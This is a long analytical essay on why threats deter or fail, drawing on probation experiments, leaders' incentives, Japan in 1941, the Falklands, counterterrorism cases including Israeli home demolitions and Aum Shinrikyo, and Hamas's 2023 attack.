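For someone who doesn't discount the future, doubling the length of a sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of serving it. For someone with a discount factor of 0.74, doubling the chance of a five-year sentence doubles the weight of the threat, while doubling its length adds 22 per cent. Mastrobuoni and Rivers cite a 2011 survey in which Steven Durlauf and Daniel Nagin found considerable evidence that more certain punishment deters, but little evidence that longer imprisonment adds much. Durlauf and Nagin suggested low discount factors as one explanation.

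Probation offers a way to test this. Courts let an offender stay out of prison on conditions such as avoiding drugs and keeping appointments. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (Hawken and Kleiman, 2009) describes how officials often let violations pass and then impose months or years in prison. In 2004 Steven Alm, a judge in Honolulu, tried the opposite in a programme called HOPE. Probationers took frequent random drug tests, and police immediately arrested anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment. The usual penalty was a few days in jail.

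In October 2007, Hawken and Kleiman randomly assigned 330 probationers to HOPE and 163 to ordinary probation. Over the next year, the HOPE group failed an average of 13 per cent of their drug tests, against 46 per cent for the others, and missed 9 per cent of their appointments, against 23 per cent. They were also less than half as likely to be rearrested. Courts sentenced them to an average of 138 days behind bars, against 267, so the programme appeared to reduce both crime and punishment. Judges varied the length of jail terms, and probationers given longer terms did not commit fewer violations afterwards. This suggests that longer terms did little more to deter violations than shorter ones, although the judges did not set the lengths at random.

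By 2015, similar programmes existed in 28 American states, and the US government had paid for a much larger trial in counties in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. The table combines Hawken and Kleiman's results with those in the National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage Over Conventional* (2018). Each comparison lists the HOPE group first.

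| | Hawaii | Four mainland counties |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 493 | 1,504 |
| Follow-up | 12 months | 21 months |
| Rearrested | 21% v 47% | 40% v 44% |
| Probation revoked | 7% v 15% | 25% v 22% |

The large reductions did not recur. Reconviction rates were also similar, at 28 per cent under HOPE and 26 per cent under ordinary probation, and HOPE cost more. Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment* that such programmes are unlikely to produce better results at lower cost for most moderate- or high-risk probationers. They note that a separate trial in Delaware also found no benefit.

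In Hawaii itself, the effects looked smaller after 76 months. The comparison may understate HOPE's effects, however, because about 35 per cent of the original control group had moved into the programme by then, according to Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes.

Poor implementation only partly explains the mainland results. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department register of programme evaluations, says the counties followed the model moderately to highly faithfully, though some did not hold violation hearings quickly. It rates the programme ineffective and kept that rating after a second review in 2021. In the programme's defence, *Still HOPEful* (Humphreys and Kilmer, 2020) points out that the main article on the trial left out drug use, an outcome the researchers had registered in advance. Drug use did fall significantly, but only 149 people took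 the test at twelve months.

HOPE punished failed drug tests and missed appointments quickly, but police and courts dealt with new burglaries much as before. The fairest test of swift punishment is whether the behaviour it targeted changed. In the mainland trial, 30 per cent of the HOPE group missed a visit to their probation officer, compared with 44 per cent of the others, and drug use seems to have fallen too. Recorded violations of all kinds were more common under HOPE, but closer monitoring would have uncovered more of them. Swift and certain penalties probably deter the acts they punish but have little effect on other crimes. Neither trial can separate the effect of speed from that of certainty, because HOPE increased both and added warnings and frequent testing.

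### From offenders to governments and firms

Anyone threatening an impatient government should try to make punishment more certain before trying to make it longer, as a judge should with an impatient offender. This advice holds for any discount factor well below 1 if the punishment is already long.

The estimates of offenders' impatience do not apply to governments facing threats. Studies of offenders include few people whom the law deters, and Lee and McCrary deliberately chose people with early arrests. Mastrobuoni and Rivers note that their discount factor of 0.74 is low compared with most estimates for the wider population. Governments that persist under sanctions are also a selected group, because earlier threats failed to stop them. But they may have persisted because they badly want what they are pursuing, and we can't learn that from offenders' impatience.

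Governments also decide collectively. A prisoner is punished for his own crime, but sanctions fall mostly on people who had no part in the decision. A patient minister may ignore a penalty because others will bear it, and an impatient one may defer to officials who expect to keep their jobs for decades. A government could therefore behave more or less patiently than its members.

Swift and mild sanctions also depend on conditions that rarely exist between states. A drug test is cheap and soon reveals a violation, and a judge can jail a probationer for three days without fearing retaliation. A single violation does little lasting harm, so a probationer who didn't believe the warning can learn from being jailed. A regulator could come fairly close to these conditions by inspecting an AI company every month and fining it for each breach. A government trying to stop a rival from secretly building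 a decisive weapon has no comparable test, and may discover the violation too late for the rival to learn from a mild sanction.

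## Do leaders facing loss of office or decline ignore threats?

A ruler may expect to lose office within a year, even though the country is likely to last for centuries. Suppose a country's people have an annual discount factor of 0.95. Their leader is equally patient but has an even chance of losing office each year, and doesn't care about sanctions that a successor would face. The leader's effective discount factor is about 0.48, so a loss of 40 in two years is equivalent to a loss today of about 9 for the leader and 36 for the country. A rival that considered only the country's interests would overestimate the strength of its threat by a factor of four.

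A leader who is likely to lose office soon has little reason to begin a ten-year weapons programme. The greater danger is that the leader will do something that might keep them in office, such as starting a popular war.

### Gambling for resurrection

The managers of a failing bank sometimes make reckless loans because a lucky result would save the bank, and they would lose little more if the loans failed. Economists call this gambling for resurrection. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea to foreign military intervention, where a head of state usually knows far more than the public, so the public has to judge by results. If the public removes any leader who loses a war, a leader who is already losing has good reason to fight on.

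The same incentive can lead a leader to start a war. Suppose a leader values staying in office at 100 and retiring safely at 0. A war would have a 30 per cent chance of success, and the leader would stay in office only if it succeeded. The country would gain 20 from victory and lose 60 from defeat, an average loss of 36. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of staying in office without a war would cut that chance to 30 per cent by fighting, but a leader with a 10 per cent chance would triple it.

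If a rival threatened to raise the country's loss from 60 to 200, the second leader would still fight, because the personal consequences of defeat would be the same. Defences that cut the chance of victory below 10 per cent would deter the leader. A personal threat might also do so, but this depends on what the leader expects after losing power without a war. In the table, prison is worth −50 to the leader.

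| Leader's prospects | Value of peace | Value of war | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of surviving in peacetime; prison after any fall | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 | Peace |
| 10% chance; safe retirement after any fall | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | War |
| 10% chance; prison only after a failed war | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 | Peace |
| 10% chance; prison after any fall | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5 | War |

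The threat of prison deters an insecure leader who can avoid prison by keeping the peace. If prison is likely either way, war becomes the leader's best chance of escaping it. Offering an unpopular dictator a comfortable exile can therefore reduce the danger of war, but only if the offer lapses once the dictator attacks. Otherwise the dictator could start a war, lose it, and still retire safely.

None of these leaders has to be impatient, because they stand to gain more years in office, which are worth more to a leader who cares about the future.

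### Are insecure leaders more aggressive?

Many rulers risk prison or worse when they lose office. Democratic Audit's *It's distasteful* (2016) reports that 6.5 per cent of non-Western rulers who left power after 1989 went to jail and 2 per cent died violently. Among rulers deposed in sub-Saharan Africa since the end of the Cold War, 23 per cent went into exile, about 8 per cent went to jail and 5 per cent died violently.

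In *Which Way Out?* (2008), the political scientist Hein Goemans stresses that leaders who fall to coups and revolts are punished far more often than those who leave office by regular means. He had argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that rulers of partly repressive regimes, such as imperial Germany, can expect exile, prison or death after a modest defeat as well as after a disastrous one. They therefore have little to gain from settling for a modest defeat while some chance of victory remains. By contrast, democratic leaders can usually expect only to lose office, and the harshest dictators can often suppress their opponents after a modest defeat.

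In *Peace through Insecurity*, Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what we would expect if insecurity alone made leaders gamble. They used data on all leaders between 1919 and 1992. Because a crisis can also cause a leader to lose office, they estimated the two effects together.

*The Politics of Diversion* finds that leaders with short time horizons behave more aggressively abroad, but only if they risk losing office unconstitutionally. This condition may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A general who expects a coup may already be facing prison, like the last leader in the table, and so may have less to lose from a failed war than a prime minister who expects to lose an election and retire. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the studies measured insecurity differently.

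There is also some doubt about whether war is so risky for leaders. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager describe a 2004 study by Chiozza and Goemans, which found that leaders were no more likely to lose office after wars than after crises. But Gottfried and Trager point out that leaders may choose the wars they expect to survive. If so, we can learn little from the finding about a leader who is considering a war that looks hard to win.

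*Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders whom people can credibly link to the decision to fight are much more likely to be punished at home if they fail to win. Prorok (2013), in a dissertation on civil wars, argues that such leaders therefore prolong wars they are losing. Threatening them with further punishment may do little to make them stop. A successor who had no part in starting the war can accept defeat more safely.

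### How leaders picture the distant future

Even a leader who expects to stay in office may misjudge a distant cost. The political scientists Ronald Krebs and Aaron Rapport argued in 2012 that scholars of international relations should look beyond discount rates to construal level theory. According to this psychological theory, people imagine distant events in general terms, focusing on whether they are desirable, and near events in concrete detail, including practical difficulties. A leader planning an invasion for next year might therefore think mostly about recovering lost territory, and begin to worry about ships and casualties only in the final weeks.

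On this account, a threat may become more effective as the moment for action approaches. Present bias would make it less effective, because an immediate gain is more tempting. The theory also suggests that even on the eve of war, when the first battle is close but its aftermath is still distant, leaders may plan the battle carefully and assume that the rest will work out. A threatener might counter this by describing in detail how a long war would go.

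Time horizons may also affect which options leaders consider. *Shifting Horizons* (Dvir 2021) argues that people with long horizons consider more policies, because they want the best eventual outcome and know that the future is uncertain. In Dvir's test, paid online participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk screened possible responses to an international conflict and then chose a strategy. Longer horizons directly led participants to keep more options during screening, but time horizons affected the final choice only indirectly.

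A second experiment, also with Mechanical Turk participants, and an analysis of leaders in conflicts from 1918 to 2015 suggested that time horizons depend on both the person and the situation, so the same leader may look further ahead in one crisis than in another. The experiments are weaker evidence about cabinets, since the participants had no office to lose and no advisers. But they suggest that a threat combined with a reasonable offer could fail if a leader with a short horizon dismisses the offer before comparing it with war.

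### Why a threat can provoke somebody who is already losing

In a study published in 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people a choice between a certain gain of 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000, and 80 per cent chose the certain gain. When they turned the gains into losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, even though the gamble would cost them more on average.

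According to prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they have now, and each additional loss hurts less than the one before. Someone who has fallen below that point may take a risk they would otherwise refuse, hoping to get back to it. Losses also weigh more than equal gains, about twice as much in later estimates.

Prospect theory implies that a government's threats should work well against a contented rival, because the rival will be especially reluctant to lose what it has. But if the government first imposes an embargo to show that it is serious, the rival may come to see itself as losing and take a gamble it would previously have rejected. It is also hard to know in advance the rival's reference point, the position from which it measures gains and losses. A government may regard territory it conquered four years ago as its own,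 or still feel the loss of islands it last held in the 1830s. An analyst who picks the reference point after the event can make the theory fit almost any decision.

Voters can make leaders similarly willing to take risks. Gottfried and Trager asked a large national sample of American adults about a dispute with Russia over resource-rich territory in the Arctic. They randomly varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much territory each side got. Presidential approval was highest when the two countries divided the territory equally. Many voters cared much more about increasing the American share from 30 to 50 per cent than about increasing it from nothing to 30 per cent.

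A president who cared only about approval might therefore reject a guaranteed 25 per cent of the territory in favour of an even chance of getting 50 per cent or nothing. When the Russian leader used aggressive language, settlements that gave the United States less than half of the territory became less popular, and approval after a successful war rose by 18 percentage points. The dispute was real, but the outcomes that voters read about were invented, and presidents have concerns besides approval. Still, public threats may make it harder for a rival country's elected leader to give way.

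### When waiting is worse than war

A declining state may have a good reason to fight even if it will probably lose. Imagine a state whose position is worth 10 a year, but which expects its rivals to reduce this permanently to 1 a year after two more years. A war now would bring a one-off loss of 10 and a 30 per cent chance of securing 10 a year for ever. If the state lost the war, it would have nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, peace is worth about 38 to this state and war is worth 50, so it fights. If it cared less about the future and had a discount factor of 0.5, peace would be worth 15.5 and war −4, so it would stay at peace.

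Only the patient state cares enough about its later weakness to start a war. A rival could deter it by threatening to raise the cost of war from 10 to 23, or by making a believable promise to leave it with 2 a year instead of 1, which would raise the value of peace to about 56. If the rival instead imposed an embargo that brought the decline forward by a year, the value of peace would fall to 29, and the threatened cost of war would have to exceed 31 to deter the state.

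*Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) explains this kind of war, called preventive war, as a commitment problem. A rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but the declining state has no way to hold it to that promise. Prospect theory also predicts that a state under pressure will gamble, but under this theory the state may choose war even if its own estimates favour peace, which a rational state would not do. The best evidence for telling the two explanations apart is therefore what leaders thought would happen.

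### Japan in 1941

Japan invaded much of China in 1937 but could not win the war there, and it depended on the United States for oil. In the summer of 1941, the Americans imposed an oil embargo, which they would lift only if Japan withdrew completely from China. Japan's leaders decided instead to seize British and Dutch colonies in South-East Asia, including the oilfields of what is now Indonesia. They also decided to attack the American-held Philippines and the US fleet at Pearl Harbor, though the American economy was more than five times the size of Japan's.

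The Japanese leaders knew they might well lose. Weisiger quotes Admiral Yamamoto telling the prime minister that Japan would do well for six months to a year, but that he had "no confidence" about a war lasting two or three years. Just after the embargo began, Admiral Nagano doubted that Japan would win even if it attacked at once. *Deterrence and War Initiation Decisions* (Michaels 2022) quotes a government paper, prepared for a conference on 6 September, that predicted a long war and called an American surrender almost impossible to expect. Doubt that the Americans would fight therefore cannot explain the attack.

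Impatience cannot explain the decision to go to war either, since the leaders worried about Japan's long-term future. Another document for the same conference warned that if Japan made concessions, the United States would grow stronger and demand more, until the empire had to "lie prostrate" at its feet. At a meeting on 30 October, the leaders agreed almost unanimously that accepting the American terms would eventually turn Japan into a third-rate power. They also saw a temporary opportunity while Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting for survival and Germany occupied France and the Netherlands. Japan was losing what chance it had as its oil ran down.

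Historians and political scientists disagree about how reasonable the decision was. As Michaels recounts, Scott Sagan thought the leaders agonised over two bad alternatives and picked the less repugnant. Ariel Levi and Glen Whyte used prospect theory to argue that they took risks to avoid large losses. Bruce Russett blamed stress, and pointed out that nobody had properly analysed how attacking Pearl Harbor would affect the American will to win. Weisiger favours the preventive explanation, because the leaders believed peace was at least as risky as war.

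The estimates made by Japan's leaders fit Sagan's and Weisiger's accounts best, because the leaders did not think peace would be better than war. Prospect theory may explain why peace looked so bad to them. They treated recent conquests in China as something Japan could not do without, while a government that saw those conquests as gains might have traded them for oil. Their hope of a negotiated peace also depended on a change in American opinion that they had no good reason to expect. They had planned the opening attacks in far more detail than the end of the war, much as construal level theory would predict, although they may have been vague about the end because they had no good plan for it.

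Deterrence therefore failed mainly because Japan's leaders feared decline and took risks that mostly made sense given their beliefs. They misjudged how long the Americans would keep fighting, but threatening them with a heavier defeat would probably have achieved little, since they already thought defeat likely. The United States might have done better to convince them that withdrawing from China would restore their oil supply and end American demands. They feared instead that it would accept the concession and attack a few years later. After Pearl Harbor, many Americans concluded that the Japanese must be insane, which helped lead the United States to demand unconditional surrender.

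### Argentina in 1982

Argentina's military junta had domestic problems that might lead a government to gamble. It had seized power in 1976, killed or abducted as many as 30,000 people, and failed to control inflation. In December 1981 General Leopoldo Galtieri took over, and in January the main political parties jointly demanded civilian rule. The junta needed a success, and made winning sovereignty over the Falkland Islands its main goal for 1982. Britain had controlled the islands since 1833, and most Argentines considered them theirs.

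On 5 January 1982, Argentina's junta ordered plans for a bloodless invasion of the Falkland Islands in case negotiations failed. In March, a dispute over the nearby island of South Georgia made it fear that Britain was about to send reinforcements, which would make an invasion impractical. It ordered the invasion on 26 March, and its forces took the islands on 2 April. Large union protests began on 30 March, after the fleet had sailed, although some commentators later claimed that the junta had invaded to distract people from them.

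The junta did not think it was taking a desperate risk. In an interview near the end of the war, Galtieri said he had judged a British military response "scarcely possible and totally improbable." His foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, was surprised that Britain would fight over a few rocky islands. Argentine forces had no plans beyond the landing, and began returning soldiers to the mainland almost immediately. The junta also doubted that Britain could retake islands some 8,000 miles away, as did many of Britain's allies.

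Britain had given the junta good reason to think this. It had fewer than fifty marines on the islands, and in 1981 it had decided to withdraw the patrol ship that supported them. British negotiators had said they would happily give up sovereignty if the islanders agreed. The British government avoided clear threats, partly because it feared they would provoke an attack. The junta also remembered that India had seized the Portuguese colony of Goa in 1961 and kept it.

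The junta's misjudgment of Britain's credibility therefore explains most of the failure of deterrence, although Weisiger argues that domestic pressure was also necessary. Earlier Argentine governments could have made the same gamble but decided it wasn't worth the risk. The junta's problems help explain why it was less cautious, but it would probably not have invaded if it had expected Britain to send a task force. A larger garrison or a plain warning well before the crisis might have stopped it. A sudden reinforcement in March could have come too late, since the junta brought its invasion forward when it feared reinforcements were coming. Impatience explains little beyond the junta's hurry to achieve something that year.

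The junta behaved more like a gambler after it had lost. Its garrison surrendered on 14 June, but for several days the junta refused to recognise a British ceasefire, and Galtieri called a rally in Buenos Aires to build support for fighting on. People in the crowd accused the military chiefs of betraying the soldiers, and the junta had to use force against them. Officers who had played no part in the war then took over the government and accepted the end of the fighting.

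## Can people who do not fear death be deterred?

Japan's leaders in 1941 and Argentina's in 1982 hoped to survive the wars they started. A suicide bomber expects to be dead before anyone can retaliate, so the prospect of prison or execution is no deterrent. Sin (2024) recounts in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition* that research on deterring terrorists began as a reaction to the attacks of September 2001. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the American government declared that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy."

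Trager and Zagorcheva (2006), in *Deterring Terrorism*, identify three arguments for the view that terrorists cannot be deterred. The first is that terrorists are irrational, so they don't compare costs with benefits. The second is that they are willing to die, so punishment cannot frighten them. The third is that they have no "return address", so a government cannot find the people it has threatened to punish. A group that wants to bring about the end of the world looks even harder to deter, because it might welcome massive retaliation.

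The argument that people who do not fear death are too irrational to deter is the easiest to answer. Armed groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that advance them. Even the political scientist Robert Pape, who thought that people willing to die could not be deterred, found that groups adopted suicide attacks because such attacks had won concessions from democracies. Groups also set ideology aside when it suits them, as al-Qaida did when it worked with Iraq's Baathists against the United States.

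### What a martyr can still lose

Someone willing to die for a cause values it highly. Suppose a militant values his life at 10 and the cause at 1,000. A 5-percentage-point increase in the chance of the cause's defeat is an expected loss of 50, five times the loss from certain death. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore argue that governments should threaten the political aims of highly motivated groups. A government can also carry out such a threat even if it cannot find the group's members, for example by arming the state they are fighting.

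A threat against a group's cause works only if the group can protect that cause by holding back. There must therefore be some arrangement that both the government and the group prefer to all-out conflict. This is often possible because most groups care mainly about a local struggle in which a distant power has little at stake.

The main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. It kept fighting after the Philippine army overran its main base in 2000. It had also opened its camps to foreign militants, including members of al-Qaida and of Jemaah Islamiah, the South-East Asian network linked to the Bali bombing of 2002. After September 2001, the American and Philippine governments threatened to have the MILF listed as a terrorist organisation, which would have made it harder for the group to raise money abroad. In November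 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of the two networks. The American ambassador later warned that the MILF's region would lose $30 million in aid unless the group cut its links with Jemaah Islamiah. By 2005 the MILF was giving the Philippine army intelligence on other armed groups.

Force achieved less against Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region that supported itself largely by kidnapping. In 2002 about 1,300 American troops and more than 3,000 Philippine soldiers took part in an operation that killed several hundred of its members. Most of its leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings.

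The MILF's foreign allies were probably not very important to it, however. It had condemned the September 2001 attacks and rejected the Taliban's call for holy war against the United States. It was also negotiating for greater autonomy at the time, so the prospect of a settlement may have influenced it as much as the threats did. The case shows that people willing to die for one aim can be deterred from pursuing another they value less.

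Trager and Zagorcheva accept that a threat cannot stop a highly motivated group whose preferences are exactly opposed to the deterrer's. For the United States, they put only parts of al-Qaida in this category. But one government may be able to deter a group that another cannot. They suggest that Hamas's conflict with Israel may be zero-sum, but that Hamas might still avoid helping America's enemies so that the United States stays out of that conflict.

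### Attackers, leaders, financiers and hosts

A large attack needs people to raise money, rent flats, obtain visas and choose targets, and most of them do not plan to die. They also have to commit early, when success is uncertain. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to a financier. At the start it has a 10 per cent chance of success, so its expected value is 10. A 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 60 is then enough to deter him. On the eve of the attack, when the chance of success is 80 per cent, the same threat is far too weak. But early preparations are the hardest to detect.

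Financiers are good targets for threats because they have assets to lose and investigators can sometimes trace them after a major attack. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore argue that governments should spend more on pursuing a financier than justice in that one case would warrant, because doing so may deter future financiers.

Governments that shelter terrorists hold territory that other countries can find and attack. They can expect harsher retaliation for larger attacks, so they may risk supporting small attacks but not very large ones. The threat of retaliation doesn't always work. In 2001 the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, refused an American ultimatum to hand over Osama bin Laden and lost power within months.

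Leaders usually want their organisation to survive, even if they praise martyrdom. In 1996, after an Israeli bombardment of Lebanon, the Lebanese movement Hezbollah agreed to stop attacking targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed to spare Lebanese civilians. Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli troops in southern Lebanon, but the agreement limited the violence. It held fairly well until July 2006, when Hezbollah captured two soldiers in a raid on Israel, and Israel responded with a month of war. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, said afterwards that he would not have ordered the raid if he had known it would lead to such a war. If he meant it, he had misjudged Israel's response, and a clearer threat might have stopped him.

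Deterrence by denial can influence all these people, including the bomber. Someone willing to die in a successful attack may still not want to die in one that fails because the cockpit door is locked.

### Demolishing the family home

A bomber who does not fear death might still care whether his parents lose their home. Trager and Zagorcheva mention threats to relatives only in a footnote, and warn that such threats could easily win support for the terrorists. The Israeli army relied on them during the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. It demolished the homes of suicide bombers and of people it suspected of helping to organise attacks.

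Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015), in *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, tested whether demolishing houses deterred suicide attacks. They recorded where 150 suicide attackers had lived and when and where the army demolished houses between October 2000 and December 2005. Violent districts had both more attackers and more demolitions, which would have distorted a simple comparison, so the researchers compared each of 16 districts with itself over time, allowing for changes from year to year. They checked whether fewer attackers came from a district in the month after demolitions there.

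They also studied "precautionary" demolitions, in which the army chose houses because of where they stood, such as near the Egyptian border or an Israeli settlement. The occupants did not have to be suspected of anything.

| | Punitive demolitions | Precautionary demolitions |
|---|---|---|
| Number studied | 628 (2001–05) | 1,172 (2004–05) |
| Attackers in the next month, per extra demolition | 5.9% fewer | 5.1% more |
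| Attackers in the next month, after an increase of one standard deviation | 11.7% fewer (about 2 houses) | 48.7% more (about 8 houses) |

The estimated effect of punitive demolitions was clear after one month but shrank almost steadily towards zero over six months. Demolitions in other districts had no significant effect, even though the army applied the policy everywhere and a bomber's family was therefore at risk regardless of where the last demolition had been. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may have been short-sighted. Walking past the ruins every day may also have humiliated people into inaction, which would not be deterrence in the usual sense.

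Arrests might also explain the fall, since the army may have broken up a cell at about the same time as it demolished the members' homes. The result held when Benmelech and colleagues excluded demolitions carried out in immediate response to an attack, which often came with other military action. But they had no figures for arrests by district, so they could not completely rule out this explanation.

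The benefit was small compared with the number of homes destroyed. In 2002, the worst year, 59 attackers came from the 16 districts. At that rate, a 5.9 per cent reduction lasting one month would prevent one attacker for roughly every 55 houses demolished, which were home to about 320 people. The true number of houses per attacker prevented was probably lower, because the army demolished more houses in the districts that produced more attackers. Benmelech and colleagues conclude that political causes mattered more than military measures in starting and ending the suicide campaign.

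The evidence on precautionary demolitions is weaker. The increase was statistically significant only in the district figures, and only when they excluded Rafah, the border town where about half of these demolitions took place. The figures also cover a period with fewer than 30 attackers. Still, the result is what we would expect if threats need to be paired with assurances, since a family that could lose its house because of where the house stood had less reason to restrain a son.

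### The objections to punishing relatives

Human rights groups have argued before Israel's Supreme Court that punitive demolitions are a war crime because they punish people for what others did. The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupying power from destroying property unless military operations make it absolutely necessary. Israeli officials claim the policy falls within this exception, and the court has repeatedly declined to interfere with the army's judgement.

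The moral objection to demolishing homes does not depend on how lawyers read the convention. After a suicide attack, the attacker is dead, so a demolition can work only by hurting his relatives. A prison sentence also hurts the prisoner's family, but the court would impose it even if he had none. Some relatives may be able to prevent an attack, and Israeli officials cite families who reported a son to save their house. But the policy also punishes parents who knew nothing and could not have avoided it.

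The Israeli army largely stopped punitive demolitions in 2005, after a military committee led by General Udi Shani opposed them, and resumed them in 2014. Shani told The New Republic that his committee had never concluded that demolitions failed to deter. Most of the committee's security professionals wanted to continue the demolitions because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers, but moral concerns and Israel's public image counted against the policy.

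### Do threats offend sacred values as bribes do?

A parent offered money for a child would be insulted, and a larger offer would be more insulting. Psychologists call a commitment that someone refuses to trade for material gain a sacred value. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether people in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict react to peace deals in the same way.

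Researchers surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Some participants said their people should never give up the land, the city or the right in dispute, however great the benefit. These absolutists made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees. The other participants also opposed compromise but did not rule it out.

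Each participant then read one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. In the first version of one such deal, Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem in return for their own state. The second added an Israeli payment of $1,000 a year to every Palestinian family for ten years. The third included no money, but Israel would formally give up what it saw as its sacred right to the West Bank.

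The money made the non-absolutists less hostile to the deal, but it made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against it. The symbolic concession roughly halved the odds of intense anger among absolutist students and cut the odds of strong support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. Atran reports in a summary published by the Library of Social Science (2016) that he and his colleagues have also studied such offers among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

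The deals were imaginary, and people who tell an interviewer that they support violence rarely commit any. The researchers could assign the deals at random but not the sacred values, so absolutists may have differed from the other participants in more than their values.

Ginges and colleagues conclude that raising either the benefits or the costs of a choice can backfire when sacred values are involved. Their experiments support only the claim about benefits, because no participant faced a threat. A threat may provoke less anger than a bribe, since a person who gives way to superior force has not sold anything. But giving way can also be humiliating, and if it is, a threat may harden opposition just as a bribe does.

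The deals also required participants to renounce something sacred, while a deterrent threat usually requires only inaction. A Hamas member can believe that Jerusalem is not for sale and still put off an attack. The experiments are therefore better evidence about compellence than about deterrence. Ginges and colleagues give the real example of Hamas, which refused to recognise Israel in 2006 despite an international boycott, unpaid salaries and the risk that Israel would assassinate its leaders. One leader, Ghazi Hamad, said Israel should first apologise for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948. A proper test would offer everyone the same deal and vary the penalty for refusing it.

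### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that the world was heading for Armageddon and that his followers would survive it. He also taught that killing people could save their souls. In 1990 all the sect's candidates lost a parliamentary election, and the sect began trying to make weapons that could kill many people.

Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) investigated these efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo* by interviewing leading members of the sect, some of them on death row. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the biological programme failed. The sect sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from vehicles, and in 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of its Tokyo building, but the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain.

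Aum Shinrikyo had more success with nerve agents. It built a factory to make about 70 tonnes of sarin, but the factory never worked properly, and the sect made much smaller amounts in a laboratory. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Although the sect expected the world to end, its targets were judges who seemed likely to rule against it in a land dispute.

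On 1 January 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the compound of the Aum Shinrikyo sect. Aum destroyed most of its stock and disguised the factory. At this point, fear of arrest led the sect to give up a weapon to protect itself.

In March, the leaders learned that the police were about to raid them. Asahara approved an attack on the Tokyo subway to disrupt the raid, and the sect's chemists hurriedly made more sarin from an ingredient one of them had hidden. On 20 March, five members punctured bags of it on trains heading towards the district that housed the national police headquarters. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 1999) reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. The sarin was impure and the attackers had no device to spray it; otherwise, many more people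 would probably have died.

In January Aum could hope to escape punishment by destroying the evidence. By March it expected a raid whatever it did, so it had little to gain from restraint. Once the police had decided to act, any warning to the sect was dangerous, and they would have done better to move sooner and more secretly. They raided the sect two days after the attack. Members still at large tried to release cyanide gas in a Tokyo station in early May, and the police found Asahara later that month. Technical failures had limited what Aum could do until arrests stopped it.

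### Hamas before October 2023

By 2023 Israel's leaders believed that they had deterred Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007, from starting another major war. They thought it had suffered badly in the fighting of May 2021 and did not want to lose Qatari money or the permits that let Gazans work in Israel. Hamas stayed out when Israel fought Palestinian Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and again in May 2023. About a week before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Israel's national security adviser, Tzachi Hanegbi, said publicly that Hamas was very restrained and understood the consequences of further defiance.

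On 7 October, thousands of attackers led by Hamas broke through the border fence, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. In February 2025, the Israeli army published the main findings of its own inquiry. The inquiry found that the army had wrongly believed for years that Hamas did not want a full-scale war, had paid more attention to Iran and Hezbollah, and had relied too heavily on the fence. More than a year before the attack, intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, but thought Hamas could not carry it out.

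The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, admitted in March 2025 that it had also failed to take the plan seriously enough. It partly blamed a government policy of buying quiet, which had allowed Hamas to arm. It said Hamas attacked partly because of Israeli conduct at the al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem and the treatment of Palestinian prisoners, and partly because Israel looked divided. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office rejected this account, and he has said that his security chiefs told him Hamas was deterred. Both agencies were investigating themselves, so they had some reason to spread the blame.

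Minutes of Hamas leaders' meetings, which Israeli soldiers found in Gaza, suggest that the calm was partly a deception. The leaders had avoided smaller clashes since 2021 so that Israel would not expect a large one. They considered attacking in the autumn of 2022, but waited while they sought help from Iran and Hezbollah.

Trager and Zagorcheva warned of this danger in 2006. A group that fears effective retaliation may stop small attacks while it prepares a massive one, and the government may relax because deterrence seems to be working. Hamas's training and written plan were better evidence of its intentions than its restraint, since a group may stay quiet either because it is deterred or because it is preparing an attack.

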